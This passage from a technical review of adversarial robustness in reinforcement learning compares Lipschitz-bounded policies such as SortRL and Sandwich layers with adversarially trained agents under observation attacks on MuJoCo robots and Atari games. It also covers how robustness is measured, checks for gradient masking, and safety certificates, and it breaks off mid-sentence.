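Andam and colleagues justify this computation with an experiment on attacker settings. For each defence, they ranked 432 PA-AD settings by the damage they did and kept the top 5%, or about 22. The lists for different defences overlapped little. An attacker that does great damage to one agent may do little to another, so a tester who reuses a few settings that worked before may be using the wrong ones.

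The table gives the natural return and the lowest return that any attacker achieved.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR without SA-Reg | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
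| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Robust Sarsa, which used the least computing time of the three attacks, did the most damage in 10 of the 18 cases. SA-RL did the most in seven, and PA-AD, which used two thirds of the computing time, in only one. Some of the differences are tiny, and these robots have only 11 or 17 readings, whereas PA-AD's advantage is greatest when there are many. Still, leaving out any one attack would have overstated robustness in at least one case. On Walker2d, for example, the PA-ATLA agent scored 4,701 under SA-RL but 1,624 under Robust Sarsa.

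Advis scored highest on all three robots, but its creators ran the comparison and chose to test each method without a borrowed SA-Reg term, which lowered the competing methods' scores. That term is part of the published WocaR method, so the −89 on HalfCheetah is the score of an incomplete version of WocaR.

In a companion paper, Andam and colleagues put the SA-Reg term back and ran the same number of attackers. WocaR then scored 4,397 on HalfCheetah, 4,444 on Walker2d and 1,151 on Hopper. It beat Advis on HalfCheetah, and by more than 2,000 points on Walker2d. RADIAL with SA-Reg also beat Advis on both. Neither paper reports Advis with SA-Reg, so it's unclear which full combination is best. The table ranks the methods when each is used alone.

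Scores also depend on how the reported agent was chosen. Andam and colleagues trained agents with many settings, discarded the weak ones after a short test, ran the full set of attackers on the rest, and reported the agent that did best. Using the same attackers to choose the agent and to score it somewhat inflates the score. Sun and colleagues instead trained 21 agents with the same settings and reported the one with median robustness. The two papers' scores are not comparable because of this and other differences, such as the length of training. PA-ATLA's worst return on HalfCheetah was 3,840 in Sun and colleagues' paper, about twice the figure in the table above.

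### Minimum, tail or mean

Testers who run hundreds of attackers against an agent need to summarize the results in one number. Andam and colleagues argue against using the mean or the median, because an agent that does well against most attackers may still do very badly against a few. They plotted the returns that five agents got against 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent with the highest mean and median got almost no return against some attackers, while another agent never had a catastrophic result.

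They prefer the minimum or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction α of attackers. With 2,328 attackers and α = 0.01, this is the average over the 23 most damaging ones. A single lucky attacker affects CVaR less than it affects the minimum, and α can be chosen to reflect how much rare failures matter. This choice can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-Reg when α is at most 0.02, but SA-Reg is ahead at larger values.

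The average across kinds of attack has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues average over five attacks, one of which is random noise. On Walker2d, their SA-Reg agent had a higher average return than ATLA (3,259 versus 3,178) but a lower worst return (1,042 versus 1,224). On Ant, their SA-Reg agent averaged 2,855 even though its worst return was −1,296.

Even Andam and colleagues' minimum is taken over attackers, not episodes. Each attacker's score is an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. SA-Reg's 401 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of about 2,100, so the agent did well in some episodes and presumably fell early in others. For a real robot, the discarded worst quarter might matter most.

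A score at one budget is also weak evidence of robustness at other budgets. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the Advis agent on Walker2d scored 3,190 at ε = 0.05, the budget in the table, but 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1.

### Attackers for smooth policies

Andam and colleagues tested no agents with a Lipschitz bound in this evaluation, though they cite Nie and colleagues' SortNet policies as related work. Their finding about attacker settings is still relevant to such policies. The best settings differed even between agents with the same architecture and number of neurons, trained on the same robot, and a bounded network differs from these agents much more than they differ from one another.

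Learned attacks may also be harder to train against smooth policies. An attacker that learns by trial and error begins with random perturbations and reinforces those that lower the return. A smooth policy barely reacts to most of them, so the attacker's early reward signal is weak, and it may need more exploration, a different learning rate or more training steps. Nobody has shown that this happens with Lipschitz-bounded policies. If it does, weak attacks will make the bounded policy look more robust than it is, and this error would favour the claim that Lipschitz bounds can replace adversarial training.

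Searching for good attack settings for every policy takes a lot of compute. Barbara and colleagues' Pong experiments covered four types of layer and five values of L. At 1,382 CPU-hours per search, 20 such policies would need about 27,600 CPU-hours for a single environment, and more if the policies read images. A random search may need less. When Andam and colleagues attacked a PA-ATLA agent with Robust Sarsa, random samples of 7 to 56 settings never beat the full grid, but larger samples came closer to it.

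The same ε can also allow different physical errors for different agents. In tests on simulated robots, ε usually applies to normalised readings, which the agent's software has divided by their standard deviation from training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* mentions scaling the attack with each agent's own normaliser. If a joint's speed has a standard deviation of 2 for one agent and 4 for another that moves more vigorously, an attacker with ε = 0.15 can falsify the speed by 0.3 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. L also refers to the normalised readings, so two policies with L = 4 can react with different strength to the same physical error.

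### Do constrained networks mislead gradient attacks?

PGD, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD all follow the gradient of the policy network. If a defence makes the gradient useless without making the network robust, these attacks fail and the score is too high. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), this can happen when the gradient is missing or incorrect, depends on randomness at test time, or is too small or too large to use.

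The last possibility does not necessarily apply to a Lipschitz-bounded network. Its gradient can never be longer than L, but a small gradient can still guide an attack. PGD in the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so dividing the network's output by 100 leaves the attack unchanged. The attack can fail if the gradient becomes exactly zero or points in a misleading direction.

Researchers who work on image classifiers use a set of checks that go back to Athalye and colleagues (2018). *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) shows what passing them looks like, for a classifier that kept 44.8% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

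- One step of PGD should do less damage than many steps. It left 76.8% accuracy.
- Attacks made for a different network should do less damage than attacks on the network itself. They left 70.1%.
- An attack with an enormous budget should always succeed. Accuracy fell to 0%.
- Random search should find nothing that PGD missed. It found nothing in 100,000 tries per image.
- A larger budget should do more damage. Doubling ε three times lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1%.

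The published evidence for smooth classifiers is reassuring. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) reports that models trained with a Lipschitz penalty pass most of these checks. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) tested a method that lowers a classifier's Lipschitz constant by setting some internal values to zero, which could easily have blocked gradients. It found no sign of masking under AutoAttack, a standard set of three gradient attacks and one that needs no gradients. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) compares the accuracy of Lipschitz networks under PGD with a guaranteed minimum computed from the Lipschitz bound. This is the strongest kind of check, because masking cannot affect the guarantee.

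The 2020 paper also shows that measured robustness can depend on the attacker's loss function. Switching PGD to a different loss produced stronger attacks on Parseval networks but not on the paper's own models. Testing with only the first loss would have overestimated the robustness of the Parseval networks.

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and the checks work less well for agents. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a truly robust model shouldn't lose much accuracy when the attack gets stronger. The SA-Reg agent on Ant lost almost 6,000 points between the maximal action difference attack and PA-AD, but PA-AD's planning over many steps explains that drop without any masking. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences for agents, reports the opposite anomaly, in which a weaker attack does more harm. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task,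 an undefended agent's score over a range of budgets fell to 0.793 of normal under a one-step attack but only to 0.848 under PGD. This would be a warning sign in a classifier, but in an agent it may only mean that the attack that changes actions most did not do the most harm. A tester who wants to detect masking in a policy should therefore compare how much each attack changes the action, not how much it lowers the return.

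SA-RL offers another check for gradient masking, because it needs no gradients from the policy. If it did far more damage to a Lipschitz-bounded policy than PA-AD and Robust Sarsa, masked gradients would be a likely cause. This check works on robots with a few sensor readings. On Pong, where Barbara and colleagues compared their layers, SA-RL usually fails to learn, so masking would be harder to notice.

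SortNet's results under attack deserve the most suspicion, because each neuron's weights shrink by a factor of ρ from one sorted input to the next. If ρ were 0.5, the weights after about the 150th input would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so a neuron reading a whole Atari image would have no gradient for more than 99% of the pixels. Those pixels have almost no effect on the output for the original image, but they could matter once the attack had changed the sorted order. A ρ closer to 1 would reduce the problem. The guarantee that the action scores change by at most ε holds either way, so the margins still give a certified action rate that doesn't depend on any attack.

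## Can Lipschitz-bounded policies match adversarially trained ones?

Nobody has shown that Lipschitz-bounded policies can match adversarially trained ones. Barbara and colleagues trained Lipschitz-bounded policies with ordinary PPO and found them much harder to attack than ordinary networks, but they didn't train any agents adversarially for comparison. Nie and colleagues found that their SortNet policies usually did better than adversarially trained agents, but they trained those policies with a loss that is a form of robust training.

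### The pendulum

Barbara and colleagues built their pendulum in the MuJoCo physics simulator and limited the motor to 1 newton-metre, compared with 2 in Farama's version. For each value of L, they trained ten policies made of Sandwich layers. They also trained ten ordinary networks of about the same size, and ran all the policies in 1,024 simulations with random starting positions. They tuned the training settings for the ordinary network and reused them for the bounded ones, so any bias from tuning favours the ordinary network.

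Without interference, the ordinary policy scored −153 and the policy with L = 4 scored −157. The ordinary policy reverses its torque across sharp boundaries, which is optimal with perfect readings. The Lipschitz bound blurs those boundaries, which lowered the score by only 4 points.

The attack was more demanding than PGD because it targeted the return. The simulator can compute how the return changes with each reading error, so the researchers used gradient descent to search for the errors that lower it most. They did this over four windows of 50 readings, about 2.5 seconds each, which let the attacker plan ahead within each window. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.11, the ordinary policy could not keep the rod upright, while the L = 4 policy held it with small wobbles. An error of 0.11 changes the bounded policy's torque by at most 0.44, but near a sharp line it can reverse the ordinary policy's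 torque, a change of 2. The two policies differed in the same way when readings arrived 0.1 seconds late, since a late reading is wrong by however far the rod has moved in the meantime.

Smaller Lipschitz bounds gave more robust policies until L = 3, where performance suffered. All the other policies reached about the same final reward. Barbara and colleagues suggest that no good policy may exist within such a tight bound, because the best policy for this task changes sharply. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) argues more generally that one constant cannot suit every region of the input, so a global bound can rule out the best policy.

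There may be a second reason. Balancing Farama's pendulum requires an L above 5. The L = 4 policies balance the MuJoCo pendulum, so its threshold must be lower. If that threshold lies between 3 and 4, no policy with L = 3 could balance it. In either case, the designer has to find a good L by trial, much as the user of SA-Reg has to find a good weight κ.

### Pong

For Pong, Barbara and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network and policies with four types of bounded layer, each at five values of L. They trained four copies of each with the same PPO settings. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The table gives the score without interference, then the smallest perturbation that made the policy lose on average, for uniform random noise and for PGD attacks in two norms. A larger perturbation means a more robust policy.

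| Policy | L | Natural score | Random noise | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL | 100 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
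| Cayley | 20 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 129 | 1.36 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The Sandwich policy with L = 10 had a natural score 0.6 points lower than the ordinary network's. No ℓ2 attack up to size 200 beat it, while an attack of size 19.5 beat the ordinary network. The Sandwich policy with L = 20 matched the ordinary network's natural score, which makes the comparison cleaner. To beat this policy, the attacker needed an ℓ2 perturbation five times as large as for the ordinary network, or an ℓ∞ perturbation four times as large.

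Spectral normalisation and AOL, the layers with the loosest bounds, never produced a winning policy at L = 20 or below. At L = 60, spectral normalisation looks less robust than no protection, but this is partly an effect of the measure, because a policy that wins by one point on average needs only a small perturbation to start losing. The measure can also overstate robustness, since a policy whose score falls from 20 to 1 still counts as unbeaten.

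The random noise column is a poor guide to the worst case. On a typical Atari input of 28,224 pixels, uniform noise of 18.7 has an ℓ2 size of about 1,800, roughly 90 times that of the aimed attack that beat the same network. The aimed ℓ2 attacks on the bounded policies tended to alter things that matter in the game, shifting the apparent position of the opponent's paddle and obscuring the exact position of the ball, though they also changed the white walls at the edges.

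Barbara and colleagues describe this 2024 workshop paper as an initial study. Its Pong attacks are all designed to maximise the change in the policy's output at each step, which is the quantity that a small L limits. The researchers did not train an attacker to lower the score over a whole game, or check whether the bounded networks' gradients made PGD less effective. Most importantly, the table includes no adversarially trained agent, so the results show only that Lipschitz bounds are better than no defence.

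### Slower learning with small bounds

Every type of bounded policy learned Pong more slowly when L was small. Barbara and colleagues do not settle on a cause but note that the Sandwich policies with L = 5 may not have finished training.

The scaling may be part of the cause. The researchers multiply both the input and the output by √L. If all the layers were linear, the output would be L·W·x, where W is the product of the weight matrices, so a training step that changed W by a given amount would change the output by an amount proportional to L. At the same learning rate, the output of a policy with L = 5 would change only a twentieth as much per step as that of a policy with L = 100. They kept the ordinary network's settings for every policy, so a higher learning rate might recover some of the lost training speed.

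The layers themselves can also slow training. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), a study of image classifiers, reports severe vanishing gradients in networks of Sandwich layers, meaning the training signal shrinks almost to nothing as it passes back through the network. The paper leaves Sandwich layers out of its main results for this reason. Sandwich layers were still the best of the four types on Pong, so the problem does not always prevent learning.

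A Lipschitz-bounded policy is supposed to avoid the extra episodes that attack-driven training collects, but slow learning could remove that advantage. ATLA needs about twice as many environment steps as ordinary training, so a bounded policy that also needs twice as many steps to learn would save none.

### SortRL

SortRL is Nie and colleagues' method for training policies built from SortNet, the architecture with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound of 1. It has three steps:

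1. Train an ordinary network, the teacher, with a standard algorithm. For the Atari games this was DQN, which learns to predict the return that follows each action.
2. Let the teacher play without interference and record 100,000 observations with the action it chose in each.
3. Train a SortNet policy, the student, on these records by minimising λ·L_copy + L_margin.

Let z be the student's action scores and a* the teacher's choice. The copying loss is

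L_copy = log Σᵢ exp(μ·zᵢ) − μ·z_a*.

The loss falls as the student scores the teacher's action higher than the others. The student's scores can barely differ from one image to the next, so training also learns a multiplier μ that makes small differences count as confident choices in the loss. The multiplier doesn't change which action scores highest.

The margin loss applies only when the student already agrees with the teacher and its margin is below a threshold θ:

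L_margin = max over i ≠ a* of zᵢ − z_a*.

This is the negative of the margin, so minimising it pushes the two highest scores apart. For the games, the threshold θ is 2.2 times the largest ε that the policy should withstand. With ε = 5/255, θ is 0.043, slightly more than the 2ε = 0.039 that guarantees an unchanged action. Training starts with a large λ so that the student first learns to play, then lowers λ to give the margins more weight.

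### Results against adversarially trained agents

Nie and colleagues first attacked each agent with ten steps of PGD. The table shows the average return on RoadRunner, a chase game. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN combine DQN with the regularisation-based methods SA, WocaR and RADIAL, and RADIAL-A3C combines RADIAL with another learning algorithm, A3C.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
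|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no protection | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| WocaR-DQN | 44,156 | 44,079 | 38,720 | 3,490 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |
| SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 39,766 | 40,905 |

At 5/255, SortRL scored 40,905, 30% more than the next-best method's 31,545. At the smaller budgets, the difference between SortRL and RADIAL-DQN is well within the reported uncertainty of more than 1,000 points. On Pong, SortRL, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and both RADIAL agents won 21–0 up to 3/255, and SortRL and the two RADIAL agents still did at 5/255. SortRL also had the best scores at 5/255 on Freeway and BankHeist. Averaged over the four games, it lost less than 1.7% of its natural return at 5/255, compared with about 18% for RADIAL.

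A large lead at the largest attack budget is hard to interpret without knowing the budgets used in training. The researchers set SortRL's threshold according to the strongest attack they wanted it to withstand, but they do not state which budgets the rival agents trained against. An agent trained against perturbations of one grey level could well collapse under perturbations of five.

Their second round of tests is therefore more informative. It adds BCL, a training scheme that raises the attack budget in stages and can be combined with RADIAL or with training on attacked observations. It also uses stronger attacks, namely 30-step PGD and several single-step attacks that start from random points. The table compares SortRL with the best rival at each budget, which is always a version of BCL.

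| Game | ε | Best rival | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 5/255 | 42,490 | 39,924 |
| RoadRunner | 10/255 | 37,865 | 35,297 |
| RoadRunner | 15/255 | 25,325 | 32,433 |
| BankHeist | 5/255 | 1,226 | 1,299 |
| BankHeist | 10/255 | 1,224 | 1,266 |
| BankHeist | 15/255 | 962 | 1,194 |
| Freeway | 10/255 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| Freeway | 15/255 | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| Freeway | 20/255 | 21.2 | 27.2 |

SortRL is ahead in six of the nine rows, and at the largest budget in every game. But an adversarially trained agent beats it on RoadRunner at 5/255, where SortRL led by 30% in the first test. The attacks in the first test were also too weak to measure robustness well. Under the stronger attacks, RADIAL-DQN's score at 5/255 fell from 23,820 to 7,195, while SortRL's fell only from 40,905 to 39,924.

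Choosing the best rival separately for each row favors the rivals, because a user has to pick one agent. On RoadRunner, the best single rival, which combines BCL, RADIAL and attacked observations, scored 42,490, 37,665 and 25,325 at the three budgets. SortRL's total across the three was higher because of its lead at 15/255.

### Robust training inside SortRL

SortRL's scores reflect both the SortNet architecture and robust training. An attacker with budget ε can shrink a SortNet policy's margin by at most 2ε, so L_margin raises a guaranteed lower limit on the margin under the worst attack. Regularisation-based adversarial training does something similar, but SA-DQN and RADIAL have to calculate their limits layer by layer at every training step, while SortNet provides one without this calculation. The scores therefore suggest that the architecture makes robust training less computationally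 demanding or more effective, but they do not show that robust training is unnecessary.

The networks that played the games were also only partly SortNet. After six SortNet layers of 1,280 neurons, Nie and colleagues added two ordinary linear layers of 256 neurons to make the network more expressive. They trained these two layers with interval bounds, the same layer-by-layer limits that many regularisation-based methods use.

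Another difference is that the SortNet student learned from a teacher that already played well. The competing policies learned to play and to resist attacks at the same time, a process that can stall at a mediocre policy. Separating these two tasks might also help ordinary networks. The paper reports neither a SortNet student trained with the copying loss alone nor an ordinary network trained to copy the same teacher under a robust loss. Without these two controls, it is unclear how much of the result comes from the Lipschitz bound.

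The experiments on simple control tasks provide no evidence on this question because they include no adversarially trained policy for comparison. On CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander, SortRL's return declined much more slowly than its PPO teacher's as ε rose to 0.2. SortRL lost a little natural return on MountainCar and LunarLander, which the researchers attribute to the margin loss.

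### Did the attacks on SortRL work?

All the attacks on SortRL rely on gradients, but SortNet provides little gradient information. Nie and colleagues set ρ, the factor by which each neuron's weights shrink from one sorted input to the next, to 0.3. The five largest inputs therefore receive 99.8% of the weight. The smallest weights round to zero, so a first-layer neuron has no gradient for nearly 99% of a frame's 7,056 pixels.

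The same obstacle made the network hard to train. To avoid sorting, the researchers estimate each neuron's output by dropping inputs at random and taking the largest of those that remain. A maximum sends a gradient back to only one input, so during training they replaced it with the smooth approximation (Σᵢ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p) and raised p from 8 to 1,000 to gradually approach the true maximum. An attacker could also use the smooth version, but the paper does not mention an attack that did. If PGD used the final, sharp version, it faced the same gradient problem that the researchers had to work around in training.

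The first attack was also weak against any network. It took ten steps of size ε/10, starting from the true image, so a pixel could reach the edge of its budget only if all ten steps went in the same direction. The 30-step attack had more steps in which to correct earlier ones.

SortRL's result on Jumper, a platform game, is especially suspect. On the training levels, its return was 9.10 both with no attack and at every budget tested, up to 40/255, which lets an attacker shift each pixel by about a sixth of the brightness range. On new levels, its return was between 4.63 and 4.70 at every budget. An ordinary PPO agent's return fell from 8.69 to 2.94 on the training levels. SortRL may have learned very wide margins on this game, but its return would also stay constant if the attack relied on a useless gradient.

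The certified action rate could separate these explanations because it does not depend on an attack. Nie and colleagues report it only for the four Atari games at a budget of 1/255, where it was between 99.7% and 100%. If these certificates are valid, PGD could have changed almost none of the policy's actions at this budget. But they may not be valid. The paper certifies every state in which the margin is at least 2ε, which is correct only if the whole network, including the two ordinary layers at the end, has a Lipschitz bound of 1. It does not explain how interval bounds, which hold around one observation at a time, guarantee this. At budgets of 5/255 and above, where SortRL has its advantage, the only evidence of its robustness is that the attacks failed.

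### Comparing the two Pong studies

Both studies include Pong, but comparing them indirectly requires a common unit. Nie and colleagues scale pixels to between 0 and 1 and write budgets as fractions of 255, so 5/255 is five grey levels. Barbara and colleagues do not state their scale, but it must be 0 to 255, because random noise of size 35 would be meaningless for pixels between 0 and 1. The Farama Foundation's documentation gives the same range for the raw greyscale images.

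The Sandwich policy with L = 10 lost at an ℓ∞ attack of 2.08 grey levels, while SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN all won 21–0 at 3. These results favour adversarial training, but differences between the studies may explain the gap. In Nie and colleagues' tests, an unprotected agent trained with A3C also won 21–0 at 3 grey levels, whereas the unprotected network in the Sydney study lost at 0.38. The attack sizes that the two unprotected agents withstood therefore differ by a factor of at least eight, which is more than the factor of about five gained from the Lipschitz bound. The learning algorithm, the number of frames the agent sees and the strength of the PGD attack could all contribute. The ℓ∞ attack also puts a policy with an ℓ2 bound at a disadvantage.

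### Copying an expert with a Lipschitz penalty

Wu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison on robots, although their policies learn by copying recorded actions, without rewards. They trained an expert for a million steps in each of four environments, recorded 100 episodes, and used these recordings to train policies to imitate it in three ways.

The first copy was an ordinary network. The second used SR²L, a regularisation-based method that trains a small network to find the false reading within ε that changes the action most, and penalises the copy for that change. The third was the Lipschitz version, which gives each layer a trainable limit cᵢ and rescales its weights to match:

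Ŵᵢ = Wᵢ · softplus(cᵢ) / ‖Wᵢ‖∞, where softplus(c) = log(1 + eᶜ).

‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute weights, which is the most a layer can stretch a change measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The product of the softplus terms is therefore a valid Lipschitz bound for the whole network throughout training. A penalty pushes this product down when it exceeds a chosen target and is zero otherwise. The network isn't guaranteed to meet the target, but its actual bound can be calculated after training.

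The table gives the return without noise, then the lowest average return under three disturbances: random noise, Robust Sarsa, and a network trained to change the action as much as possible. The reading error was at most 0.03 for the robots and 0.10 for CartPole.

| Task | Ordinary copy | SR²L | Lipschitz penalty | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 / 889 | 3,182 / 873 | 3,330 / 1,094 | 50 |
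| Walker2d | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,418 / 1,379 | 4,370 / 2,268 | 30 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,449 / 2,430 | 5,313 / 3,548 | 5 |
| CartPole | 483 / 186 | 440 / 177 | 473 / 207 | 10 |

The Lipschitz penalty had the highest worst return on all four tasks and reduced return very little without noise. But SR²L had a lower worst return than the ordinary copy on three of the tasks, so outperforming it is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Wu and colleagues used one penalty weight for SR²L on every task but varied the Lipschitz target from 5 to 50.

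The gain on Hopper is also small relative to the spread, as the worst returns of 889 and 1,094 have standard deviations of about 500 between episodes. With 300 episodes each, the averages are fairly precise for these agents and attackers. But the episodes come from only four trained attackers of each kind, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

The bounds guarantee almost nothing on Hopper. With a Lipschitz target of 50 and an error of 0.03, each motor command can change by up to 1.5, while commands only range from −1 to 1. Any gain on this task must come from the penalty's effect on the learned network, much as with an ordinary smoothness penalty. The bounds do restrict the policy on Humanoid, where commands range from −0.4 to 0.4 and the target of 5 limits the change to 0.15.

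The attacks also favour the Lipschitz version. On every robot, the most damaging attack was a network trained to change the policy's action as much as possible, which is what a Lipschitz bound restricts. Robust Sarsa lowered the ordinary copy's return on Walker2d only from 4,378 to 4,377, although it was the most damaging attack in many of the large tests on the same robots. The paper describes only one group of settings for Robust Sarsa. No attacker in these experiments learned to lower the return over a whole episode.

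### No test on robots against learned attackers

Nobody appears to have tested a Lipschitz-bounded policy and an adversarially trained one against the same learned attackers in continuous control. This is the most important gap, because such attackers work best on robots with a few sensor readings, and tests without them have repeatedly made fragile agents look robust.

The large evaluations do not include Lipschitz-bounded policies. Andam and colleagues mention robust architectures as a related direction but compare only attack-driven and regularisation-based methods, and their companion paper covers only the regularisation-based ones. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares PPO with SA-Reg, RADIAL, WocaR and its own method, CAR-PPO.

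CAR-PPO's results on Hopper indicate what a bounded policy would have to match. The agent earned 3,566 without an attack and at least 1,990 under six attacks with a budget of 0.075, including SA-RL and PA-AD. Wu and colleagues' Lipschitz copies earned 3,330 without an attack and 1,094 under weaker attacks with a smaller budget. The comparison is not fair, because the copies learned from 100 recorded episodes and the two papers may scale the sensor readings differently, but it does not support the idea that a Lipschitz constraint alone is enough.

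According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots used Lipschitz constraints mainly to reduce shaking, and often imposed them by penalizing the policy's gradient. A robot that walks without shaking may still fall when an attacker chooses its sensor readings.

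## What happens when the two are combined?

Hardly anyone has combined a Lipschitz-bounded policy with adversarial training. The only direct result covers a single Atari game and relies on a weak attack. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from a study of safety certificates, robot experiments in which a smoothness penalty greatly improved other robust training methods, and work on image recognition.

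### A robustly trained teacher

Nie and colleagues normally train SortRL by having a SortNet student copy an ordinary DQN teacher. On BankHeist, they also tested SortRL-RADIAL. The table gives the average return under a ten-step PGD attack and the share of actions certified at a budget of 1/255.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
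| DQN, no protection | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 98.2% |
| SortRL, DQN teacher | 1,324 | 1,326 | 1,315 | 1,318 | 99.7% |
| SortRL-RADIAL | 1,343 | 1,341 | 1,345 | 1,341 | 99.9% |

At 5/255, the combination scored 23 points more than SortRL with an ordinary teacher and 159 more than RADIAL alone. But Nie and colleagues don't explain how they trained it. Their appendix describes only DQN and PPO teachers, so the combination's name is the main reason to think its teacher was a RADIAL agent.

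If so, the adversarial training happened in a different network from the one that played. The teacher plays without interference and the student copies its actions, so RADIAL's loss can affect the student only through the moves the teacher chooses. Without an attack, the RADIAL teacher scored 24 points more than the DQN teacher, and its student scored 19 points more than the DQN student. Most of the student's 23-point gain under attack therefore probably comes from copying a better player. The rise in certified actions may mean that a smooth network can copy a robust teacher with wider margins, but the rise is only a quarter of a percentage point.

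The result might not hold on other games. On Freeway without an attack, RADIAL-DQN scored slightly less than plain DQN (33.2 against 33.9), so copying it might have made the student worse. BankHeist was a favourable choice because RADIAL-DQN beat ordinary SortRL there at every budget up to 3/255. Nie and colleagues left SortRL-RADIAL out of their tests with stronger attacks, where RADIAL-DQN's score at 5/255 fell from 1,183 to 519. As future work, they suggest combining SortRL with BCL, which raises the attack budget in stages.

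### Training a safety certificate

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, compared adversarial training with two uses of a Lipschitz bound. They applied all three to a second network, V, whose purpose is to prove that the policy is safe. V gives each state a number, much like an energy, and has to meet three conditions:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
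- V falls by at least d at every step until the agent reaches its goal.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is larger than β.

V starts at or below β and only falls, so the agent can never enter an unsafe state. V also has a lower limit, so it cannot fall forever, and the agent must eventually reach the goal.

The threat in this study is a push that moves the next state by up to δ in each coordinate. The policy then sees the new state correctly, so these are not observation perturbations. To withstand the pushes, V has to fall by at least d for every state within δ of the predicted one. Wang, Wu and Singh tried to achieve this in three ways:

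- **Adversarial training** runs PGD to find the state within δ of the predicted one where V is highest, and lowers V there.
- **The neighbourhood bound** requires V to fall by d + L·δ at the predicted next state, where L is a Lipschitz bound for V. A push can then use up at most the extra L·δ.
- **The global penalty** pushes L below a chosen target, so that the ordinary fall of d leaves room for pushes of up to d/L.

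The policy and V were trained together. After each round, a verification program searched for states that broke the conditions and added nearby states to the training data, until it found no more violations. The table shows the largest push for which the program could prove that the conditions hold, averaged over five runs. It also shows the success rate under larger pushes chosen by PGD, averaged over two trained models. In the docking task, a small spacecraft must approach another.

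| Training method | Pendulum: proven push | Pendulum: success at 0.01 | Docking: proven push | Docking: success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0042 | 39% | 0.0086 | 34% |
| Adversarial training | 0.0081 | 89% | 0.0124 | 17% |
| Neighbourhood bound | 0.0062 | 69% | 0.0154 | 86% |
| Global penalty | 0.0072 | 70% | 0.0163 | 83% |

Adversarial training did best on the pendulum, and the two Lipschitz methods did best on docking. On docking, the adversarially trained system was trained with pushes of up to 0.01 and did worse than the ordinary system at 0.05. Wang, Wu and Singh attribute this to a known weakness of adversarial training, which often fails against pushes larger than those used in training. But on the pendulum, the adversarially trained system was trained with pushes of up to 0.005 and still had the highest success rate at 0.01. The pendulum's proven pushes also vary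 a lot between runs. The global penalty raised the proven push from 0.0015 to 0.0084 in the paper's main results, but from 0.0042 to 0.0072 when averaged over five runs.

The Lipschitz bound alone accounts for little of what the program proved. The pendulum's target of 3 is an ℓ2 bound, which becomes 3·√2, or about 4.2, for a push that changes both state variables by up to δ. With d = 0.005, the bound guarantees safety only for pushes up to about 0.0012, a sixth of what the program proved. The penalty seems to have helped mainly by making the network easier to verify.

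Wang, Wu and Singh never combined any of the three methods, and they put no Lipschitz constraint on the policy. Their results show that neither approach is always better for training a certificate, but they don't show whether the benefits add up when the methods are combined, or whether either method makes a policy robust to false readings.

### Adding a smoothness penalty to other methods

There is stronger evidence that robust training methods can gain from a limit on how much the policy's output changes. Andam and colleagues proved two inequalities that split the return lost to an attack into two parts. The one for RADIAL is

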